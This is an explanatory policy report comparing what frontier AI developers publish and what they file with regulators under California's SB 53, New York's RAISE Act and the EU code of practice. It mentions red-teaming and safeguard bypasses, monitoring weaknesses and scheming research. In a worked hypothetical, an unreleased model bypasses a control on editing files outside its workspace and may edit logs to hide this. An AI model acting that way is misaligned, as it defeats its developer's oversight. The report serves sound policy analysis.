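# What AI developers tell the public and what they tell regulators about managing catastrophic risk

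## The two sets of documents and who reads them

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies write regularly about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm through help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. (The EU uses a wider category, "systemic risk", and each law sets its own threshold for which companies it covers.) They publish some of this writing on their websites and give some only to a regulator, or to outside reviewers who have agreed to keep it confidential. The two sets of documents overlap only partly, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how they should relate.

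Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers, small AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding the missed traffic later required going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the period, which produced 1,197 high-risk flags. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming (deliberate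 attempts to break the safeguards). Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The public learned of this on 14 August 2026 from Anthropic's Risk Report, which gave the numbers and the cause and conceded that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low, the rating in its February report, to low. It redacted a separate incident in full, although a Claude model that it had asked to check the draft rated that incident among the most informative about model alignment. A security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic described specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

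Outside reviewers saw more than the public did. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published reviews of two sections of the August report, one on 20 October and the other on 5 November. Neither covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where the gap appears. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on the February report, gives an example of what such a reviewer receives. METR got five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

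The Next Web's account doesn't mention a regulator, and it isn't obvious that the developer had to notify one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR reference for laboratory staff, summarises the incidents that developers must report in California. These include death or injury from loss of control, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. A filter left off, with no known harm, doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

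Two months earlier, information had travelled in the opposite direction. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and their report reached the US government, which imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern. Anthropic cut off all users, so customers learned that something was wrong before anyone had publicly explained what. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised to notify government counterparts of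 significant bypasses and to show them its threat intelligence before publication. This account comes entirely from Anthropic.

### The documents

Developers write all of the documents below. What varies is the occasion and the reader.

| Document | What it covers | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk in general | Standing document, revised from time to time | Anyone |
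| Model report | One model's capabilities, test results and safeguards | Usually at release | Anyone, in the published form often called a system card; the European AI Office, in the form the EU's code of practice calls for |
| Risk report | An argument about how much risk the developer's models, unreleased ones included, now pose | Periodically | Anyone, with redactions; some reviewers see the whole |
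| Incident report | What went wrong with a model | Between one and fifteen days after discovery in California, two and fifteen in the EU | Public authorities, chiefly California's Office of Emergency Services and the European AI Office |
| Summary of internal-use risk | The developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |

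A regulator filing is any document, whatever it contains, that a developer sends to a public authority and that the authority does not publish. The quarterly summary and an unpublished model report sent to Brussels are both filings. The deadlines are from Kodama and Chen.

The risk report is the newest of these documents and the least settled. Anthropic published the first one under its current framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The August edition is 186 pages long, and the company publishes a new one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

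Redaction, the removal of passages before others see a document, creates a second version of a report. Anthropic showed all the text redacted from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) to METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. That is a fairly demanding arrangement. In its later report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to "some" external reviewers.

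How a developer marks what it has left out of a document also matters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) came out of an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme (covertly pursue aims of its own). It recommends publishing the argument's structure, assumptions and thresholds, along with part of the evidence, and clearly describing what is missing. It holds that such a document serves regulators and reviewers better than one that seems complete but relies on private material without saying so.

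### Models in use before the public knows of them

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, but they use their best models internally first. Internal use means a developer's use of its own models, released or not, in its research and operations. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. The model has an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it.

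Developers may never release some models. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than its best released system. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and has not put it through its full set of pre-release tests. A reporting duty that began only at release would not have covered it.

According to Delaney and colleagues, people outside the company should care about these models because the models can access training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that a thief would need to run it). Staff may also work with variants that lack the usual safety filters. A misbehaving model or a disloyal employee could use this access to sabotage safety research, tamper with the training of the next model, or steal the weights, and outsiders cannot test a model they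 do not know about.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define internal deployment by task. They include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. They want developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly, because a section in a system card could miss what happens between releases.

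### Testing, auditing and attesting

An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or a safeguard to find out what it does. METR tested a model when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September 2026, and a safeguard when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

An audit of a company takes in much more, including who makes decisions, how security works in practice and whether staff follow the published framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes this organisation-wide view and proposes AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit can give. The contractor episode shows why the difference matters. A test of the biological classifiers might well have found them in good order, because the trouble lay in where they were not running. Somebody had to examine the company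 to find that. (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports; when the August report came out, it had not used it.)

An attestation is an independent party's signed conclusion on whether a stated claim meets stated criteria, and it is narrower and more formal than an audit. The claim might be that blocking classifiers ran on all contractor traffic in a given quarter. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are similar but looser, since METR comments on the company's reasoning and evidence without certifying a claim of that kind.

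Outside evaluators also publish findings, and their contracts with developers affect what the public can read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. A contract for such a review may include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication. The clause makes companies more willing to take part, but the public may learn only that a review took place. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied nonpublic information for METR's Frontier Risk Report and agreed that METR could publish without their approval. METR still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the scope of outside assessments or on how assessors should disclose the results.

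### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Developers and their advisers give three main reasons for withholding material. The first is that some details are dangerous, since a description of where a monitor fails also shows people how to get past it. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues would put a company's defences against its own insiders in a confidential annex. The second is protecting trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a company divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new training run well before release. The third is candour. A company that must publish whatever it finds may not look very hard, and it may speak more openly to a reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality.

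One reason to publish, on the other hand, is the hope that independent experts will catch what the developer missed. The examples that Charnock and colleagues give come mostly from testers with confidential access, so they support outside scrutiny more directly than they support publication. Publication also helps the public hold developers accountable, because anyone can compare a published claim with what the developer does later. Readers could see Anthropic revise its February rating because the original was public. People also want to compare companies, which requires roughly the same kind of document from each. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards.

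### From promises to duties

These disclosures were voluntary at first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2023 several leading developers told the US government they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and some offered the UK government early access to models. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, shortly before the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made further commitments (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024). The British government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and had added more signatories by the following February. In the seventh commitment, the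 firms promise to be open with the public except where openness would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). More detailed information that can't be made public should go to "trusted actors", including the firms' home governments. Legal duties followed. The EU's AI Act has a code of practice whose signatories had to comply from August 2025, California's SB 53 was in force by January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027.

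The Seoul wording does not specify who weighs the risk against the benefit. In practice, developers have made that judgment themselves, and Anthropic's stated test for redacting commercial information (harm out of proportion to any public benefit) is close to the Seoul wording. Kolt and colleagues had proposed a more fixed rule for who receives each kind of information. Details of training would go only to government, while risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information in return. The proposal does not include the general public as a recipient.

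People now hold four competing positions on who should see developers' safety evidence. Some want developers to publish the full safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and leave out only what would be harmful to publish. Others want developers to give the full version to a regulator and a summary to the public. A third group wants to keep the review inside government, where officials would test models and read the evidence without publishing it. A fourth wants independent auditors to examine evidence that the public cannot see and state publicly whether the developer's claims are correct.

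## What current laws require to be published and to be filed

California, New York and the European Union divide safety documents between the public and a regulator in different ways. California requires developers to publish most of the documents and file a confidential summary about internal use of their models. New York copied most of this but set tighter deadlines and has a regulator that can write rules. Under the EU's code of practice, a regulator receives a long, almost unredacted report on each model, while the public gets at most a summary.

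### Which developers owe these documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by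 the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds and definition.

The EU's rules apply more widely. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. Article 55 sets out the duties for these models in fairly general terms, and the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice gives the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta does not appear on the Commission's list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

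In the table, OES is California's Office of Emergency Services, and DIGIT is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE, from 1 January 2027 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations; "large" above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
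| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, review it yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | Same | Full text to the AI Office within five business days of adoption; yearly review; public summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk |
| Model report | Published by the time of release; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Full text to the AI Office by the time of release; later updates; public summary on the same condition as the framework |
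| Summary of internal-use risk | Large developers file with OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify | Large developers file with DIGIT every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts | No separate document |
| Incident report | To OES within 15 days of discovery; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To DIGIT within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | To the AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
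| Registration | None | Disclosure statement from large developers, renewed at least every two years | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet the threshold |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failures over registration | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

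The European fine is for breaching the AI Act, not the code, which is voluntary. The Commission has been able to impose it only since August 2026. The gap in scale is still large. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million.

### What California makes public

The main public document SB 53 requires is a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how a large developer approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, but it must then comply with its framework, and the state can penalise it if it does not. This makes once-voluntary promises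 legally enforceable, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

The second document is the transparency report, due before or at deployment. A smaller frontier developer's report must include a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so outside testing can last months without requiring a report.

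A developer may redact either document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for redacting permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The California Legislature did not give OES or anyone else the job of checking redactions, and the developer doesn't have to send the state the unredacted text. Presumably the developer has to keep the text so that the Attorney General can obtain it in a lawsuit, but the statute contains no procedure for that.

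Developers can also leave out a good deal without redacting anything. The transparency report only has to contain summaries. On a plain reading, a developer that omits an unfavorable test result from a summary has not redacted it, and so does not have to tell the reader about the omission. The rule on marking redactions therefore works best for the framework, which the developer has to publish as a separate document, and rather badly for the evidence about a particular model.

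The ban on false statements limits selective summarising. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban is not expressly limited to published documents, so it should also cover false statements in confidential filings. A company would also find it awkward to publish that its monitoring covers all internal use while describing a gap to OES. But someone would have to compare the two documents to notice the contradiction, and only a few officials can read the one sent to OES.

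### What California receives in confidence

SB 53 requires large developers to send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The summary is due quarterly or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing, which OES does not have to approve. The law does not define an assessment, set a length for the summary or list what it must contain, so the contents depend on what the developer chose to assess and how briefly it chose to summarise it. A developer that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it might be in breach of its own framework, which must cover how it assesses this risk. OES has no express power to demand the assessment behind the summary.

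Apart from incident reports, California's regulator is entitled to no more information about a released model than anyone can read in the system card. The other information that only the regulator receives is about developers' internal use of their models.

The California Legislature exempted these filings, along with incident reports and whistleblower reports, from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. The legislature said publishing them could endanger people or hinder the response to an incident. OES must also restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

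Under SB 53, OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but internal-use summaries are not on that list. This omission could matter because only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, and it isn't clear from the text whether OES may show that office a summary that contradicts a company's public claims. From January 2027, OES must also produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but it does not have to report on the internal-use summaries.

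The bill came to require less public disclosure as it moved through the legislature. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025. These amendments moved assessments of internal use into confidential filings with OES. In the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's official digest describes this filing only after the amendments. Before them, the bill would have required developers to publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" how they test for catastrophic risk. The amendments replaced that protocol with the present framework, which describes how a developer "approaches" a set of subjects. An earlier round of amendments had removed a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor starting in 2030.

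Every frontier developer must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue could therefore miss an incident-reporting deadline without facing the $1 million fine.

### New York's version, just before it takes effect

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 and the amendments that gave it its final form on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 very closely. The provisions on the framework, the transparency report, redactions and misleading statements are nearly word for word the same. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, where California's law uses "approaches". Gluck,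 in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect, or may modestly signal that the state expects more about operations. That seems right, since the ten subjects are identical.

For developers, the main practical difference between the California and New York laws is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days from discovering the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation open. The New York State Senate's text keeps California's list of what counts as an incident, so developers must report the same events in both states.

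DIGIT also has more freedom to share what it receives. It may pass internal-use summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. These rules avoid the gap in California's. In its yearly report, due from January 2028, DIGIT can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, subject to the usual exclusions for trade secrets and security. Developers need DIGIT's agreement to use a schedule other than the quarterly one.

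Large developers must also register. Each must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers corporate identity, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but no safety information. DIGIT will publish the list of registrants without the contact details.

Rulemaking power may prove the most important addition. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to disclose what happened after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. New York can therefore change what developers must publish and what they must file without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which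 would have to act on them.

New York's law appears to contain a drafting error. The consolidated text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) exempts from public disclosure the reports on internal-use risk that developers submit "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but that section covers publication, and the duty to file the reports is in section 1422. The drafters most likely adapted California's exemption, whose cross-reference is correct, after moving the filing duty to another section. A court would probably read the exemption as they intended, since section 1422 also requires a confidential channel and restricted access. Still, someone requesting the reports under New York's open-records law could argue that the exemption does not cover them, an argument that is not available in California.

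By late November 2026, New York had most of the administration for the act in place. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Hochul had appointed Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time hire, as deputy director for the act. The state had opened a registration portal, and a new research centre at Binghamton University is to help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). (The Paypers also notes that an Illinois law taking effect on the same day as the New York act adds independent audits.) The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has issued guidance requiring large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and to file internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of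 each calendar quarter. The act does not specify whether the first summary must cover the last months of 2026.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

A signatory of the EU code's safety chapter must give two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. One of these, the framework, covers roughly the same topics as the American framework: when the developer runs extra evaluations, the risk tiers it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, the mitigations each tier requires, and who inside the company is responsible. The developer must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has already reached, an estimate that Californian law does not require.

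Before putting a model on the EU market, a developer must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report, which has no American equivalent. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the chapter specify what the report must contain.

Under Measure 7.1, the developer outlines the model's architecture and describes its capabilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, and how people have used it and are likely to use it, including to develop or oversee other models. The developer also explains how it intends the model to behave and provides the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request.

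Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its decision to go ahead by explaining in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. This is the nearest thing in current law to a compulsory safety case, although the code does not prescribe a form for the argument.

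Under Measure 7.3, the developer provides detailed evidence. This includes the results of all relevant evaluations, an account of how it ran and scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The random choice matters because a regulator who sees only examples the company picked has little way to judge whether the summary scores are fair. The developer also compares the risk with and without its mitigations, describes the limits of its safeguards, explains its security measures, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

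Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, or a justification if no independent evaluator took part. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the risk landscape more generally, such as a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report it wrote at release when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include new capabilities, a serious incident and a near miss. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

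Under Measure 7.7, the developer gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, and any update within five business days of completing it. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to redact. Trade secrecy, the first ground for redaction in both American statutes, is not a ground for redacting the report to the AI Office. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version with the justification and the landscape changes arrives on time. Users could therefore have a model for three weeks before the Office sees the test results.

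Under Measure 10.2, the public gets little. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it may remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report has to include a high-level description of the risk results and mitigations, but a developer can skip the summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the first decision falls to the developer. Unlike California's rule, the measure does not require a developer to describe and justify each redaction.

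If a company sells in both the United States and the EU, the American statutes require it to publish some information at release, and the EU code also requires it to give the AI Office a fuller report. Having that report doesn't by itself allow the AI Office to publish it, because the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential business information.

### One finding under three regimes

Suppose a developer that falls under all three regimes is using a new, unreleased model for its internal research. On Monday 1 February 2027, an engineer discovers that the model has been bypassing a control meant to stop it from changing files outside its workspace. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks.

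In California, the first question is whether an event is a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth applies even without such harm, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

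Each part of that definition leaves room for argument. If the model edited its logs to hide the changes, the deception is fairly plain. If it used a path that no one had thought to block, it circumvented the control without obviously deceiving anyone, and the statute does not define "deceptive techniques". The behaviour is not an incident if the engineer found it during a test meant to provoke it, however deceptive the model was. It is less clear whether it counts if the test was meant to provoke something else. The statute also gives no baseline for a "materially increased" risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that changing some files demonstrates little about the risk of fifty deaths, or that a model that hid its actions from a monitor might do so again when more was at stake. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides that nothing reportable happened, it doesn't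 have to tell OES that it considered the matter.

If the finding qualifies, the company must report it to OES by 16 February. This deadline assumes that the discovery happened on 1 February, when the engineer saw the behaviour, rather than later, when the company's lawyers concluded that it met the definition. SB 53 does not specify which date counts. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. OES does not automatically receive logs or transcripts.

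If the finding doesn't qualify, it can still reach OES in the developer's next summary of internal-use risk, up to three months later on the default schedule. But it will appear there only if the developer assessed the episode as a matter of catastrophic risk and thought it important enough to include. OES might see only one sentence about it, or nothing.

New York applies the same definition of an incident but sets a shorter deadline. If the engineer's discovery supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the report is due on Thursday 4 February, twelve days before California's deadline. If the finding is not an incident, it belongs at most in the first-quarter summary, due by 30 April under the guidance that the National Law Review describes. However, RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a model that runs on servers in another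 state for staff in California may fall outside the act until its release. The text leaves unclear whether one researcher logging in from Manhattan would bring the model under the act.

In the EU, the finding is probably not a reportable incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, but changing files in the wrong directory is not such a breach.

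The finding would reach the AI Office, if at all, through the model report. If the developer released the model in Europe on 1 March, the report would be due that day, or by 22 March if the developer sent an interim version first. Every signatory has to assess the risk of loss of control, and the report must cover the model's tendencies and the limits of its safeguards. A developer could hardly justify its decision to release while leaving out a recent case of the model getting past a control. But the chapter does not list failures of internal controls as a separate item, so the company would again decide how much detail to give. If the discovery came after release, the developer would have to decide whether it materially undermined the original justification. The code gives a near miss as an example of something that can, which suggests that the report would need an update, but the code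 requires the update only within a reasonable time and sets no fixed deadline.

If the company never releases the model, the AI Office may never hear of the finding. The model report is required only for models placed on the market, and a recital in the AI Act (explanatory text that guides interpretation) excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code or training data for the company's next commercial system might well count as essential, but the recital doesn't settle this. The American states have the better rule for this case, at least on paper, because their duty to file applies to internal use even if the model is never released.

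In every jurisdiction, the public is the last to be informed. If the developer releases the model, the American transparency report must summarise the risk assessments made under the developer's framework. Gluck reads this as including assessments of internal use, in which case the system card would contain at least some trace of the February finding. The statutes don't expressly go that far. They refer to assessments "from the frontier model", and they separately require internal-use assessments to be sent to the regulator in confidence. A developer could defend either reading. If the model stays inside the company, the developer doesn't have to publish any document about it, and an incident report would reach the public at most as part of an anonymous total in a yearly report.

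At least in California, the engineer can also go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 protects employees who do so if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. That section does not cover an engineer who has a different job and found the problem by chance, although California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of violations. RAISE has no whistleblower provisions.

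## The case for publishing the full safety argument

If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the people who fell ill would not be customers or shareholders of the company that built it, and they would have had no say in its release. Supporters of full publication conclude that a developer owes the public its reasons for thinking a model is acceptably safe, with enough of the evidence for outside experts to check those reasons.

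*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) argues for publishing the details of tests that check whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons. Governments and independent experts need those details, it says, to avoid both too much caution and too little, especially when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, because the developer often can't reverse that decision. It adds that company teams will make mistakes, because testing for dangerous capabilities is a young discipline and they often do it against a launch date. Developers already share many details with government institutes, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) acknowledges, but a wider pool of reviewers could find problems that one institute misses.

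McCaslin and colleagues also point to companies that misled the public about safety. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the tobacco industry used flawed research to promote smoking as safe. These cases support publishing the methods behind safety claims rather than simply publishing more. Tobacco companies had research to cite, but their readers had no way to see how bad it was. Readers of a long safety report that leaves out its methods would have the same problem.

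Publication also lets people hold a company to what it wrote, either through SB 53's ban on false statements or by comparing this year's promises with last year's.

None of these authors wants developers to publish instructions for making a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out a hazardous detail if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that party in the public report. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for testing methods with commercial value. The developer would still publish its reasoning, its results and its doubts. This only works if developers don't label details hazardous when they are merely embarrassing. Even these proposals for full publication therefore rely on an independent party to read the confidential parts.

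### Critics who find SB 53 too weak

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls SB 53 a good first step but lists what it lacks. Nobody systematically verifies that companies keep their commitments, and no agency can update the requirements as the technology changes. If a company discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law doesn't require the company to reduce it. The law also sets no minimum standard. ARI sees nothing in SB 53 to prevent a large developer from publishing a framework that admits it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. The company could also drop any commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

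ARI preferred the pre-amendment version of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

ARI draws on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led. The report supports the case for publication only up to a point. It says that "transparency alone is insufficient", gives tobacco as its example, and concludes that companies' claims need independent verification. Its position would presumably be that a full public safety argument is necessary, but that someone should still check the facts it relies on.

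Some members of Congress now want to go further than California did. As introduced, the Frontier Act would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports, and larger ones to publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent compliance audit (Hashim, *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version as one of three serious bills under consideration by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. ARI's fear that Congress would simply copy SB 53 now looks less pressing, although none of these bills is law yet.

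### What a reader needs in order to check a report

Suppose a developer claims that its new model would not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. To check this, a reader first needs to know exactly what threat the developer considered. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with about $15,000, whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the most dangerous agents on the US government's control list. A reassuring test score for such a group may be little evidence about the risk from a well-funded laboratory, so readers cannot judge whether the test was relevant if the report refers only to "biological risk."

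The reader also needs to know the threshold and that the developer set it before seeing the result, because a developer that already knows the score can always set the threshold just above it. In another sample text, the developer tells an outside party in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, the level that science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would call for more tests, but it would not prove that the model has expert skill, since the test is easier than laboratory work.

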